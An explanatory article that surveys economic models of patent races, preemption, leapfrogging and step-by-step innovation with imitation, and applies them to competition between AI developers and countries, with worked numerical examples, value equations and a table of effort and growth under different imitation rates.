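# Patent races, step-by-step innovation and imitation: what economic models say about leads in AI

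## What are these models, and what does a lead in AI mean in them?

In economics, a patent race is a contest in which the first to reach a discovery takes most or all of the reward. It doesn't have to involve a legal patent, as long as the winner earns much more than everyone else. Economists have modelled such contests since the late 1970s, mainly to find out how much rivals spend on research and whether a firm that falls behind keeps trying. In later models of step-by-step innovation, two firms in the same industry make a series of improvements rather than compete for a single discovery, and the firm behind must catch up before it can take the lead. Several economists have recently applied this work to the companies and countries that develop artificial intelligence.

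Suppose one AI developer's best model is some months ahead of its rival's. The rival does its own research, but it also learns from the leader by reading its publications and hiring its former employees. It also puts large numbers of questions to the leader's model and trains its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The leader has to divide one budget between chips and researchers, which move it further ahead, and screening accounts, guarding secrets and going to court, which don't improve its technology but make it harder to copy.

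In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publicly accused three Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Anthropic alleged more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and some 16 million exchanges, and attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it used such data to train its K3 model. Leading developers now slow down accounts that show signs of automated extraction and try to disrupt the proxy networks behind them.

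### Hazard rates, values and plans

Nobody knows in advance when research will succeed, so most of these models treat discovery as random. They describe it with a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate of 1 percent a month gives a chance of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent, over a year. This is less than 12 percent because each month's chance applies only if the event has not already occurred. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses this example for an AI catastrophe, and the arithmetic is the same for a discovery.

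Hazard rates from separate sources add up. Suppose the follower has a 3 percent chance a month of catching up through its own research and a further 5 percent chance through copying. The 5 percent is the imitation rate, usually written h, and the total of 8 percent is the catch-up rate. The average wait is then 1/0.08, or 12.5 months, and the follower has a 62 percent chance of catching up within a year. If the leader's spending on protection cut the imitation rate to 1 percent, the average wait would be 25 months and the probability 38 percent. This comparison assumes the follower's own effort stays the same. In reality the follower might try harder or give up, and the leader might reduce its effort, so the models also need to include what each firm stands to gain.

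That account depends on the value of a firm's position, which is the profit the firm can expect from where it now stands, minus its research costs, with later money counting for less than money today. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, treats this value as the price of an asset. The asset's owner gives up the interest that money could have earned, and in return gets the current cash flow plus the expected gains and losses from changes in position.

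A formula in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, shows the calculation in its simplest form. Suppose a firm works alone on the last stage of a project, with a prize V, a hazard rate θ, research costs c per month and an interest rate r. Its position is worth (θV − c)/(r + θ). With a prize of $100 million, a hazard rate of 10 percent a month, costs of $4 million a month and interest of 1 percent a month, the position is worth about $54.5 million. If the firm faces an identical rival that would take the whole prize by finishing first, the value falls to (θV − c)/(r + 2θ), or about $28.6 million, even though the firm's own research is unchanged.

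The sum has more terms for a leader in a continuing contest. In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000) calculate it as current profit, minus research costs, plus the chance of moving another step ahead times the gain from doing so, minus the chance that the follower draws level times the resulting loss. What a firm will pay for research therefore depends on the difference in value between its current position and the one it would reach. What a leader will pay to avoid imitation likewise depends on how much it would lose if the follower drew level.

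Each firm's best plan depends on the other's. An equilibrium is a set of plans such that no firm could do better by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Aghion and colleagues also require that a firm's research effort depend only on the size of the current gap and whether the firm is ahead or behind. A developer two steps ahead therefore behaves the same way whether it got there last week or has been there for years. This is a Markov perfect equilibrium, which Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, define for a wide class of games as an equilibrium in which plans depend only on past events that still affect payoffs. They defend the concept on the grounds that events that no longer affect payoffs should not influence plans, and that it often reduces a large number of possible equilibria to a few.

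The restriction excludes a bargain in which two developers hold back only because each would punish a past breach. The economist Ariel Rubinstein, whom Maskin and Tirole quote, also objected that a player who has seen an opponent do something unexpected seventeen times in a row should expect it the eighteenth time. Maskin and Tirole answer that this describes players who are unsure of each other's preferences, and that a different version of the equilibrium allows such players' beliefs to change. AI developers surely have this uncertainty to some degree.

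Using only the gap also assumes that the absolute level of technology does not matter. In Aghion and colleagues' model this is true by construction, because an equal percentage fall in both firms' costs lowers prices but does not change profits. It is less obviously true of AI, where better models may speed up the research that produces later ones.

### What a follower can do

The models differ most in what a follower can do, and the oldest have no real follower. In *Market Structure And Innovation*, Loury (1979) assumed that each firm makes a single payment and then finishes at a random date. A larger payment gives the firm a higher hazard rate, and the first to finish wins. If the contest runs until someone succeeds, a firm's chance of winning is its hazard rate divided by the sum of all firms' hazard rates. Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated the problem in *Market Structure and Innovation*,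 and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, compared the speed of research, the number of laboratories and the risks they take under different kinds of competition.

*Dynamic games of innovation* (Reinganum, 1981) and *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) let spending vary over time. In the 1982 model, firms accumulate knowledge, but each new piece is as likely as any other to bring success, so the knowledge a firm already has does not improve its odds.

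Economists call such models memoryless. In them, a firm with ten years of failed experiments has the same chance of success tomorrow as a new firm that spends the same amount today. Fudenberg and colleagues objected that this is hardly a race, since nobody can ever pull ahead. Doraszelski sets a firm's hazard rate equal to λu + γz^ψ, where u is current effort and z is accumulated knowledge. The model is memoryless when γ is zero, but when γ is positive, a head start in knowledge raises a firm's chance of success. Knowledge can also decay in this model, for instance when experienced staff leave. AI developers carry over code, data and trained models from one project to the next, so a memoryless model is a poor guide to a lead in AI, though most later models still use its arithmetic.

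In some models where past work counts, a follower can leapfrog the leader, which means passing it without first spending time level with it. In one example from Fudenberg and colleagues, research has two stages, a preliminary invention and then a patentable design. The firm with less experience may make the preliminary invention first, and its chance of winning the contest then jumps above its rival's. In another example, each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, so a follower can speed up and get past before the leader responds. They use the word only for overtaking in knowledge, so a firm that is behind and stumbles on the final discovery has been lucky but has not leapfrogged. The value of a small head start depends heavily on whether leapfrogging is possible.

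Aghion and colleagues assume that a follower cannot leapfrog the leader. It catches up at a rate equal to its own research rate plus the imitation rate, and a single success brings it neck and neck with the leader, however many steps behind it was. Either firm may then take the next step. Ruling out leapfrogging is natural for copying in AI, because querying a rival's model can at best give a developer what the rival already has. The assumption suits a follower's own research less well, since a new training method could take a developer from second place to first in one release.

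### Reading the terms in AI

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, a step is a fixed percentage cut in the labour needed to make one unit of output. One of their graphs uses a factor of 1.135 per step, so a firm five steps ahead produces at about 53 percent of its rival's cost. The closest counterpart in AI is a fixed improvement in what a model can do for a given price. A new model generation is a looser counterpart, because the size of the improvement varies between generations. Some recent work does not use steps. Gan, for example, measures capability on a continuous index from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field.

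The leader and follower may be firms or countries. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, write about two firms but note that the players could also be states, while Gan models a leading and a following country. The choice affects what counts as a spillover, which is knowledge that a rival gets without paying its full cost. When an engineer moves between two American laboratories, one firm's lead over the other may shrink while the country's lead over China stays the same.

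The models also define profit differently. In Fudenberg and Koh, profit is a continuing flow that rises with a firm's own technology and falls with its rival's. This fits a business that sells access to its models by subscription or by use. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and those that arrive earlier have better odds of winning it. The payoff excludes revenue from customers during the race. For countries, Gan replaces profit with the value of survival and an additional value of strategic control, and acknowledges that there is no evidence to guide the choice of either number.

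Imitation in AI covers distillation, published methods, staff who change employers, and stolen secrets. The models represent it in different ways that are easy to confuse. In Reinganum's model, it is a consolation payment that the losers receive at once and at no cost when somebody else succeeds. In Aghion and colleagues' model, it is a monthly chance that the follower catches up completely. In Gan's model, diffusion from the leader closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month. The same percentage therefore means different things in the last two models. If the leader stands still and the follower only copies, an imitation rate of 10 percent a month leaves the gap unchanged after one month in about nine cases out of ten, while diffusion of 10 percent a month always shrinks it by a tenth.

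### Where the fit is poor

A patent race ends when someone wins it, but AI developers release one model after another, and a successful release protects a developer's position only briefly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that a developer with 27 percent of the market would, if it stopped releasing new versions, lose its position at a rate of 2.07 log points a year. At a steady rate, that would leave it with about an eighth of its former share after twelve months. Economic models with an endless series of steps fit this pattern better than models with a single prize. Gan's model does have an end point, when someone first develops AI that surpasses human scientists, but Gan describes the idea that the danger stops there as a substantive assumption, not a result. If the danger would continue past that milestone, conclusions that depend on the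 assumption may not hold.

Patents matter little in AI. Developers keep rivals from using their work mostly through secrecy and control over who may query their models. Aghion and colleagues interpret their imitation rate mainly in terms of patent law and regulation, which a government sets and a firm takes as given. An AI leader can lower the rate itself, at a cost, so the rate becomes partly the leader's choice.

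AI also has more than two rivals. Gan notes that five AI developers (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused are further competitors. Aghion and colleagues call their two-firm assumption strong, partly because it lets only firms already in the market innovate. With three or more developers, the leader may gain little from guarding its secrets if a follower can copy the developer in second place.

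Gan separates two ways to measure a lead. The capability gap is the distance between two models on some scale, and the calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Neither equals the catch-up time, which is how many months the leader could halt and still be ahead. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the follower starts six months behind by the calendar and needs twelve months to reach a halted leader. Both figures are inputs taken from a forecast, not measurements. Months and capability also do not convert at a fixed rate. Along Gan's full-speed path, the first half of the capability index takes about 15 months and the second half about 3, so a three-month lag is a gap of half the index at the very end but about a twenty-fifth at the start.

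Developers also have models they have not released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a delay between when a developer gains a capability and when that capability becomes visible and earns profits. Two companies can therefore have equally capable released models while one has a much more capable model internally. Which lead matters depends on the question. Customers respond to released models, and distillation requires a model that outsiders can query, but an unreleased model may already be helping with its developer's research.

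### Monopoly and lasting leads

The word monopoly can refer to research or to sales. A firm has a monopoly in research when it is the only one still working towards the next discovery, which is what Fudenberg and colleagues mean by a monopoly position in R&D. A firm has a monopoly in the market when it makes all or nearly all the sales, even if rivals are still doing research. Dasgupta and Stiglitz already treated competition in research and competition in the product market separately, and either can disappear without the other. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, when the two products are perfect substitutes, the firm with the lower cost earns all the profit, but its rival can still do research and catch up. Conversely, one developer might be the only one training the next generation of models while several others still sell the current one.

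A lasting lead means that the same developer stays ahead for a long time. It requires neither kind of monopoly, because rivals can keep doing research and keep their customers. In the earlier example, cutting the imitation rate from 5 to 1 percent a month raised the average life of the lead from 12.5 to 25 months, while the follower kept doing research and selling throughout.

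## When does a small head start end the race?

A leader preempts its rival when its position makes the rival leave the race or never enter it. In the most extreme case, which Fudenberg and colleagues call epsilon-preemption, any head start is enough, even a single day. Economists already knew this could happen in models without chance, where the firm ahead is certain to finish first. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that it can also happen when discovery is random, so the follower might get lucky. The follower's decision depends on whether it can ever become the favourite. If it can't, it should quit, even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

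### Experience that a follower cannot overtake

In their first model, a firm's hazard rate rises with the time it has spent on research. The two firms have the same abilities and costs, neither can speed up its research, and a firm that stops cannot come back. The firm that starts first therefore always has more experience than its rival, as long as it keeps going. Research loses money at first because an early discovery is unlikely, but each month of research raises the chance of success later.

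Epsilon-preemption then requires two conditions. One is that a firm working alone would expect to make a profit over the whole project:

∫ e^(−rt − M(t)) (μ(t)V − c) dt > 0

Here μ(t) is the hazard rate after t years of research, V is the prize, c is the yearly cost and r is the interest rate. M(t) is the hazard rate added up over the first t years, so e^(−M(t)) is the chance that the firm is still searching at that point. The other condition is that two firms that started together and never quit would each expect a loss. This means the same formula must give a negative result when 2M(t) replaces M(t), since either firm may end the race.

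Suppose the prize is $100 million, research costs $20 million a year and interest is 5 percent. The yearly hazard rate starts at zero and rises by 0.1 with each year of experience. A firm working alone then expects a profit of about $12.3 million, while two firms that start together and never quit each expect to lose about $7.8 million. The lone firm expects a profit and the two rivals expect losses for any prize between about $85 million and $118 million. Below that range even a lone firm would not start, and above it both firms could afford to stay.

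Now suppose one firm has a month's head start. If both kept going until one succeeded, the follower would win about 49 percent of the time. But the follower quits at once, and working backwards from a later point in the race shows why.

About five months after starting, the leader has enough experience to expect a profit even against a rival that never quits. From then on, the follower cannot drive it out. The follower is still almost a month and a half from that point, so it would expect a loss from staying and has to leave. In its fourth month, the leader would still expect to lose money against a rival that never quits, but it carries on because it knows the follower will leave within weeks. The follower knows this too, so it has no reason to hold out until the fifth month. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the follower's first day.

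This argument fails if a firm can bind itself to a plan. If the follower had irrevocably committed to continuing research until the discovery was made, the leader would expect a loss from staying in the race and would quit. Fudenberg and colleagues exclude such commitments by requiring each firm's plan to be its best choice at every point the race might reach, a condition called subgame perfection. A developer that has signed long contracts for chips it cannot resell may come close to making such a commitment.

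Followers in real industries often keep competing. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites studies by Khanna (1995), Lerner (1997), and Czarnitzki and Kraft (2004), which found that trailing firms tried to catch up and that being the challenger strengthened the incentive to innovate. Fudenberg and colleagues also regard epsilon-preemption as an extreme case. A prize large enough for two firms can prevent it, as in the example above. In their second model, the market is too small for two firms, but both may compete because a lucky follower can get ahead. In their third, a follower close behind may compete because it can catch up before the leader notices.

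### Luck that puts the follower ahead

Suppose research has two stages, a preliminary invention and then a patentable design, and both firms learn immediately when either completes the first stage. The prize is still $100 million, the interest rate is 5 percent, and each stage costs $20 million a year. The hazard rate is now a constant 0.5 a year in each stage, which gives a firm a 39 percent chance of completing a stage within a year.

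The calculation works backward from the second stage. Being in that stage is worth $54.5 million to a firm alone there and $28.6 million to each of two firms. These values are the same as in the earlier monthly example because every rate and cost is larger by the same factor of five.

Next, suppose only one firm has made the preliminary invention. If the trailing firm completes the first stage, it gains a position worth $28.6 million. Its chance of doing so is 0.5 a year, so its expected gain is $14.3 million a year. The research costs $20 million a year, so the firm quits. If it stayed until somebody won, its position would be worth about minus $5.4 million.

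In the first stage, both firms can foresee that whoever makes the preliminary invention will have the second stage to itself, a position worth $54.5 million. Each firm has a 0.5 chance a year of making it, so research brings an expected gain of $27.3 million a year, which exceeds the cost of $20 million. Both firms therefore do research, and each position is worth (27.3 − 20)/(0.05 + 1), or about $6.9 million. Competition in the first stage is profitable only because one firm will drop out before the second. If neither ever quit, each would expect to lose about $1.6 million over the whole race.

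On average, the first stage lasts a year, and the winner then works alone for another two. A monopoly in research still emerges, but it goes to the firm that makes the first-stage invention. With constant hazard rates, it makes no difference when each firm started.

If the prize were above $124 million, the firm that is behind would expect to recover its costs, and both firms would continue to the end. With a prize of $100 million, the firm that is behind would stay in the race if either its own research or copying raised its chance of completing the first stage above 0.7 a year.

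A head start matters again if experience raises the hazard rate in the first stage. Fudenberg and colleagues find three possible outcomes, depending on the model's parameters. The follower may quit at the start, continue up to a certain date, or continue until the leader makes the preliminary invention, and perhaps beyond. The second outcome can occur because the reward for overtaking falls over time. If the follower makes the preliminary invention early, the leader gives up and the follower has the second stage to itself. Later, the leader has enough first-stage experience to carry on even if it is overtaken, so the follower would still face competition. A follower that has not yet made the preliminary invention may then find that research no longer pays.

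In these models a firm either does research at a fixed rate or stops. John Vickers let firms vary their effort in his 1985 Oxford doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*. He found that firms in a race with several stages work hardest when they are close together and near the finish. He also analysed a contest in which the prize goes to the first firm to get a set number of stages ahead. Once a gap opens, both firms cut their effort sharply, and the leader will very probably win, although the follower stays in the race until the end. Variable effort is a better description of a large AI developer, which can move chips and staff to other work without closing its research programme.

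### Firms with different stakes

Fudenberg and colleagues assume that both firms value the prize equally. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, drop that assumption. In their model, the firms take turns spending money to move towards a finishing line. Luck plays no part, and each firm sees everything the other does. The winner often behaves exactly as it would without a rival, and competition affects it only at the beginning, if at all. The loser stays out because it knows that the other firm would outdo any effort worth making.

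Whether a firm is far enough ahead in this race depends on each firm's distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how efficient it is and how heavily it discounts the future. In an example from Vickers, the time between moves becomes very short, progress equals the square root of spending and both firms discount the future equally. A firm that values the prize four times as highly as its rival then wins from up to twice as far from the finish. A firm that starts behind can therefore preempt the leader if it values the prize enough.

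It therefore matters whether the established firm or the challenger has more at stake. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that the established firm does. They treated the race as an auction for a patent that would let a challenger into a monopolist's market. Suppose a monopoly is worth $90 million, and two competitors would each have a business worth $40 million. These proportions follow from a standard model in which demand falls in a straight line as price rises and firms with equal costs choose how much to produce. The challenger will pay up to $40 million for the patent. The monopolist will pay up to $50 million, because losing the patent would cut the value of its business from $90 million to $40 million. It therefore wins with a bid of $40 million. Tauman, Weiss and Zhao (2017) note that the monopolist may then neither use the technology nor license it.

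The result holds whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors would earn together, but it requires a single patent and a single incumbent. Vickers shows that if any one of several patents would let the challenger in, the monopolist must win them all to keep it out. With two patents, the monopolist would have to pay $80 million to avoid a loss of $50 million, so it lets the challenger in.

Keeping a newcomer out is also harder when there are several incumbents. Suppose two incumbents each have a business worth $40 million, and a third competitor would reduce the value of each business to $22.5 million. Each incumbent would lose $17.5 million if the newcomer entered, but the newcomer would gain $22.5 million, so it can outbid either incumbent acting alone. Each incumbent would also prefer the other to pay for keeping the newcomer out. AI has several leading developers and many possible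 routes to a competitive model, so buying up every route looks impractical.

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) had reached the opposite conclusion about incentives. Suppose a monopolist's current technology is worth $60 million, and a new one that would make it obsolete is worth $100 million. An outsider would gain the full $100 million by inventing it, but the monopolist would gain only $40 million because the new profits would replace its old ones. Economists call this the replacement effect.

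The two arguments make different assumptions about what happens if the monopolist does nothing. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between what a firm earns if it invests in research and what it earns if it doesn't. *Product Innovation Incentives* points out that Arrow's monopolist is secure, so it keeps its $60 million if it does nothing. In the auction, a monopolist that does nothing loses much of its business to the challenger.

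When discovery is random, an incumbent monopolist keeps its current profits until somebody succeeds, and its own research brings that date closer. Reinganum, in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1984), concluded that the incumbent therefore invests less than a challenger and makes the discovery less than half the time. Suppose a new technology is worth $100 million, the old one earns the incumbent $3 million a year, interest is 5 percent, and a hazard rate of x costs 1,000x² million dollars a year. In equilibrium, the challenger chooses a hazard rate of about 4.0 percent a year and the incumbent about 2.9 percent, so the incumbent wins 42 percent of the time.

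Reinganum's result applies to inventions that make the old technology obsolete, or nearly so. With smaller improvements, a successful challenger would have to share the market with the incumbent, and the incumbent again puts in more effort to prevent this.

Reinganum attributed the disagreement with Gilbert and Newbery to uncertainty. Gilbert and Newbery replied that the order of moves mattered more. They constructed an example without uncertainty in which both firms choose their spending at the same time and the challenger is more likely to win. Vickers concluded that uncertainty and the order of moves both matter.

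If the losing firm cannot recover its spending, moving first is a disadvantage. In the $40 million patent example, an incumbent that moves first must spend the full $40 million to keep the challenger out. If the challenger has to move first, it stays out because it knows the incumbent will outbid it, and the incumbent wins for almost nothing. This result is hard to accept in a model of a race, and Vickers took it as a reason to let firms make a series of decisions instead of one.

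Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that their conclusion also assumes firms cannot sell patents. If they can, the firm that is better at research wins, and the two firms then combine their patents and share the monopoly profit. Gilbert and Newbery answered that an incumbent could equally buy the challenger's research inputs and do the work itself. Vickers thought competition authorities would be very unlikely to allow a licensing deal that created a monopoly, which weakens Salant's objection.

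How much a leader invests also depends on whether new firms can enter the race. In *Innovation by Leaders* (2004), Etro assumes that the leader commits to its research spending before its rivals choose theirs. With a fixed number of rivals, the leader invests even less than in Reinganum's race, because spending less leads its rivals to spend less too, which prolongs its current profits. With free entry, holding back no longer prolongs those profits, because newcomers take up any profitable opportunity the leader leaves. The leader then invests more than any other firm. Long-lasting leadership can therefore be a sign that a market is easy to enter.

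The evidence shows more persistence in innovation than Arrow's effect alone would suggest. In a 2014 survey cited by Kiedaisch, Le Bas and Scellato classified 25 of 33 recent studies as finding that innovative firms tend to keep innovating, and only two as finding little such persistence. But this does not show that preemption is the cause, since a leader may simply be better at research, as Etro acknowledges.

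The replacement effect is probably weak in AI. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that a developer that stopped releasing new versions would lose most of its market share within a year. Its current profits would soon disappear whether or not its own research replaced them.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

A follower can also get ahead if the leader is slow to notice what the follower is doing. In the third model of Fudenberg and colleagues, research involves no luck, and the first firm to complete a set number of steps wins the prize. In each period a firm may take no steps, one step at low cost, or two steps at more than twice that cost. It knows how far its rival had got by the end of the previous period, but not what the rival is doing now. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has done more research in total wins, and a coin toss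 settles a tie.

Suppose the prize is $100 million, one step costs $5 million and two steps in the same period cost $15 million. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two steps away. If the leader took only one step, the follower could take two, draw level and have an even chance of the prize. If the leader always took two steps, the follower would quit, and the leader would waste $10 million on the extra step. Both firms therefore randomize. In equilibrium, the leader takes two steps 70 percent of the time and one step otherwise, while the follower takes two steps 20 percent of the time and otherwise quits, so the follower draws level in 6 percent of cases.

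When the firms are level and four steps from the finish, both go at full speed and together spend $60 million on research that a lone firm would do for $20 million. A follower two or more steps behind quits, because the leader would notice it catching up before it drew level and could speed up in time to stay ahead.

The longer the delay, the further behind a follower can be and still compete. Fudenberg and colleagues halve the delay while keeping total research the same, and find that the follower now competes only if it is within half a step. As the delay shrinks towards zero, so does the largest gap at which the follower competes, and the outcome returns to epsilon-preemption. That gap equals the progress the leader makes, at its economical pace, during one delay. For example, if rivals learn of each other's progress every six months, a follower six months behind at that pace may still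 try to catch up, but if they learn of it every month, a follower two months behind quits.

When the firms are one step apart, a larger prize makes both try harder and makes the follower more likely to overtake the leader. It doesn't help a follower that is two steps behind. In this model, the follower's expected profit is zero however close it is to the leader, because any expected profit from catching up would make the leader more careful. Fudenberg and colleagues think this result is a special case. With enough uncertainty about discovery and a long enough delay, more than one firm could expect a profit.

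Secrecy can also make firms hold out for a more valuable invention before they patent. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms that each improve an invention in private, at random moments, while paying a running cost. The first to apply for a patent ends the contest and gains an advantage. If each firm could see the other's progress, fear of being second would make one willing to patent a slightly less valuable invention, the other would then lower its own standard, and so on. When progress is private, neither firm knows whether its rival is close to applying, so this chain of reasoning stops early. Both still lower their standards over time, because a rival that has worked longer is more likely to be ready.

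Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the contest lasts longer on average when progress is private than when it is public. Their model doesn't cover whether a follower would quit, since the follower decides only when to claim. The nearest equivalent in AI is deciding when to release a model. By their reasoning, a developer that cannot see its rivals' unreleased work should be in less of a hurry than one that knows a rival is about to overtake it, though it should grow more anxious the longer it waits.

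The follower's secrecy matters most in determining who stays in the race. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that epsilon-preemption would return if the leader could perfectly monitor the follower's research. If the follower hides a large training run until the model is finished, the leader has no chance to respond during the run. But if the follower announces its plans, or its staff talk freely, the leader can save its extra effort for when it faces a real threat. The leader, by contrast, may benefit from publicizing its own progress, because a follower that knows it is hopelessly behind will stop spending.

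Secrecy of this kind protects only followers that are already close to the leader, but it can work even if it is brief. AI developers usually learn what a rival has built when the rival releases it, and by then the follower may have caught up.

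## How does imitation affect innovation when followers must draw level first?

In a race for a single prize, a firm that falls behind often has good reason to quit. The step-by-step model that Aghion and colleagues published in 2001 has no final prize, and a firm that falls behind can always catch up. Copying the leader has two opposite effects on innovation in this model. It shortens the time a lead stays profitable, so every firm tries less hard. It also brings rivals level more often, and firms do the most research when they are level.

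Most earlier models of economic growth included only the first effect. They assumed that outsiders make all the innovations, and an outsider earns nothing until it succeeds, so faster copying could only reduce its reward. Aghion and colleagues instead assume that firms already in business do the research, and copying can lower what such a firm earns now as well as what it would earn after innovating. A leader whose rival has just caught up has lost much of its profit and can win it back only by innovating again.

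### Profits and research costs

The model economy contains many industries, each with two firms that sell similar products and compete on price. Consumers spend the same total amount, set at 1, in each industry. A parameter α, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the two products substitute for each other, and competition is fiercer when α is higher. When the two firms are level, each earns a profit of (1 − α)/(2 − α). This is 0.5 when α is 0, about 0.33 when α is 0.5, and 0 when α is 1, because firms with identical products and costs undercut each other until the price equals the cost.

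A leader earns more. If the two firms' products are perfect substitutes and each step cuts costs by a factor of 1.135, the leader keeps about 12 percent of industry sales as profit when it is one step ahead and about 47 percent when five steps ahead. If the firms compete at all, their combined profit is lower when they are level than when one of them leads.

A firm pays βx²/2 per year for a research hazard rate of x, where β sets the general cost of research. Doubling the rate therefore quadruples the cost. Because the first small amount of research costs almost nothing, a follower in this model keeps trying when a follower with a fixed research bill would quit.

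### The value of leading, being level and following

Let Vₙ be the value of being n steps ahead, Wₙ the value of being n steps behind, and V₀ the value of being level. The leader does research at rate xₙ and the follower at rate yₙ, and their yearly profits are πₙ and π₋ₙ. With an interest rate r, the three values satisfy:

rVₙ = πₙ + xₙ(Vₙ₊₁ − Vₙ) − (yₙ + h)(Vₙ − V₀) − βxₙ²/2

rV₀ = π₀ + x₀(V₁ − V₀) − x₀(V₀ − W₁) − βx₀²/2

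rWₙ = π₋ₙ − xₙ(Wₙ − Wₙ₊₁) + (yₙ + h)(V₀ − Wₙ) − βyₙ²/2

The first equation puts the earlier calculation of a leader's value in symbols. The second equation contains x₀ twice because level firms make the same choice. The first x₀ is the firm's own chance of taking the lead, and the second is its rival's. In the third equation, the follower may fall another step behind or draw level, and imitation, at rate h, helps it draw level at no cost.

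Each firm does more research until the cost of a slightly higher rate equals the value it expects to gain. This gives simple rules for effort:

xₙ = (Vₙ₊₁ − Vₙ)/β and yₙ = (V₀ − Wₙ)/β

If β is 1 and taking the lead would raise a level firm's value by 1.2, the firm chooses a research rate of 1.2 a year. At that rate, the average wait for a success is ten months if nothing else intervenes.

### A lead of at most one step

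The equations have an exact solution if a leader stops doing research once it is one step ahead. This is nearly true when steps are very large, because a single step then gives the leader almost all the profit it could ever earn. This simple case shows clearly how imitation affects innovation, but AI leaders plainly do keep doing research, and when leads can grow, a large gap may discourage a follower.

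With only one possible gap, the model needs just two research rates, x₀ for each level firm and y₁ for the follower. Subtracting the level firm's equation from the leader's removes the values themselves and leaves the differences between them, which equal β times the efforts. Doing the same for the level firm and the follower gives a second equation:

x₀²/2 + (r + h)x₀ = (π₁ − π₀)/β

y₁²/2 + (r + h + x₀)y₁ = (π₀ − π₋₁)/β + x₀²/2

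The first equation is quadratic, with the solution x₀ = √((r + h)² + 2(π₁ − π₀)/β) − (r + h). Substituting x₀ into the second equation gives y₁.

The imitation rate appears in the first equation only where it is added to the interest rate. A yearly imitation rate of 100 percent therefore affects how hard a firm that is level with its rival works to innovate, just as a rise in the interest rate from 5 to 105 percent would. Either one makes the future profits from a lead worth much less today.

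The follower's own research threatens the leader's position, but a level firm faces an equally costly threat of falling behind. With quadratic research costs, the two threats cancel out, so the follower's research does not appear in the first equation. In this special case, a level firm has less incentive to take the lead if its rival could then catch up by copying, but not if its rival could catch up only through its own research.

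How often the firms are level follows from the rates at which they enter and leave that state. Two level firms separate at rate 2x₀, because either can succeed, and a follower catches up at rate y₁ + h. In the long run, the share of time they spend level is therefore:

μ₀ = (y₁ + h)/(2x₀ + y₁ + h)

The industry's best technology improves only when the firms are level, since a leader does no research and a follower only reaches what already exists. If γ is the factor by which one step cuts costs, the growth rate is:

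g = 2μ₀x₀ ln γ = [2x₀(y₁ + h)/(2x₀ + y₁ + h)] ln γ

### A worked example

Suppose the interest rate is 0.05 a year, β is 1, and yearly profits are 1 for a leader, 0.2 for each level firm and 0 for a follower. Without imitation, each level firm's effort is √(0.05² + 1.6) − 0.05, or about 1.22, and the follower's is about 0.60. The table gives the results for five imitation rates. Growth per unit of step size is the average number of steps the best technology advances in a year.

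| Imitation rate h (per year) | Effort of each level firm | Follower's effort | Average time level (years) | Average life of a lead (years) | Share of time level | Growth per unit of step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.67 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.18 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 1.39 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
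| 5 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 3.21 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.29 |

Level firms make the most effort in every row because taking the lead adds 0.8 to a firm's yearly profit, while catching up adds only 0.2. Without imitation, the follower's effort is about half that of a level firm. This is more than the profits alone would suggest, because catching up also gives the follower the chance to take the lead later. For the same reason, it would do some research even if catching up added nothing to its yearly profit.

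Both firms' efforts fall steadily as imitation rises, but growth rises at first. The two columns of average times show why. The industry alternates between the firms being level and one firm leading. Each full cycle advances the best technology by one step, so growth is one step divided by the average length of a cycle.

Without imitation, a cycle lasts 2.08 years, and the technology stands still for 1.67 of them while the follower catches up. Raising h to 0.5 shortens that wait by almost half a year and lengthens the time the firms are level by only a fifth of a year. Once h is 2, the follower catches up in less than six months, so faster imitation can shorten the wait only a little more. Raising h from 2 to 5 shortens it by about three months but lengthens the level phase by more than twenty months, because each firm has little incentive to take a lead it will lose within weeks.

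The composition effect is the change in total innovation that occurs because imitation alters how often firms are level. It operates even while each firm's effort in a given position falls. The follower weakens this effect by doing less research of its own. Starting from no imitation, a small increase in the imitation rate h leads the follower to cut its own research rate by about 64 percent of that increase, so its total catch-up rate rises by only about 36 percent of the increase.

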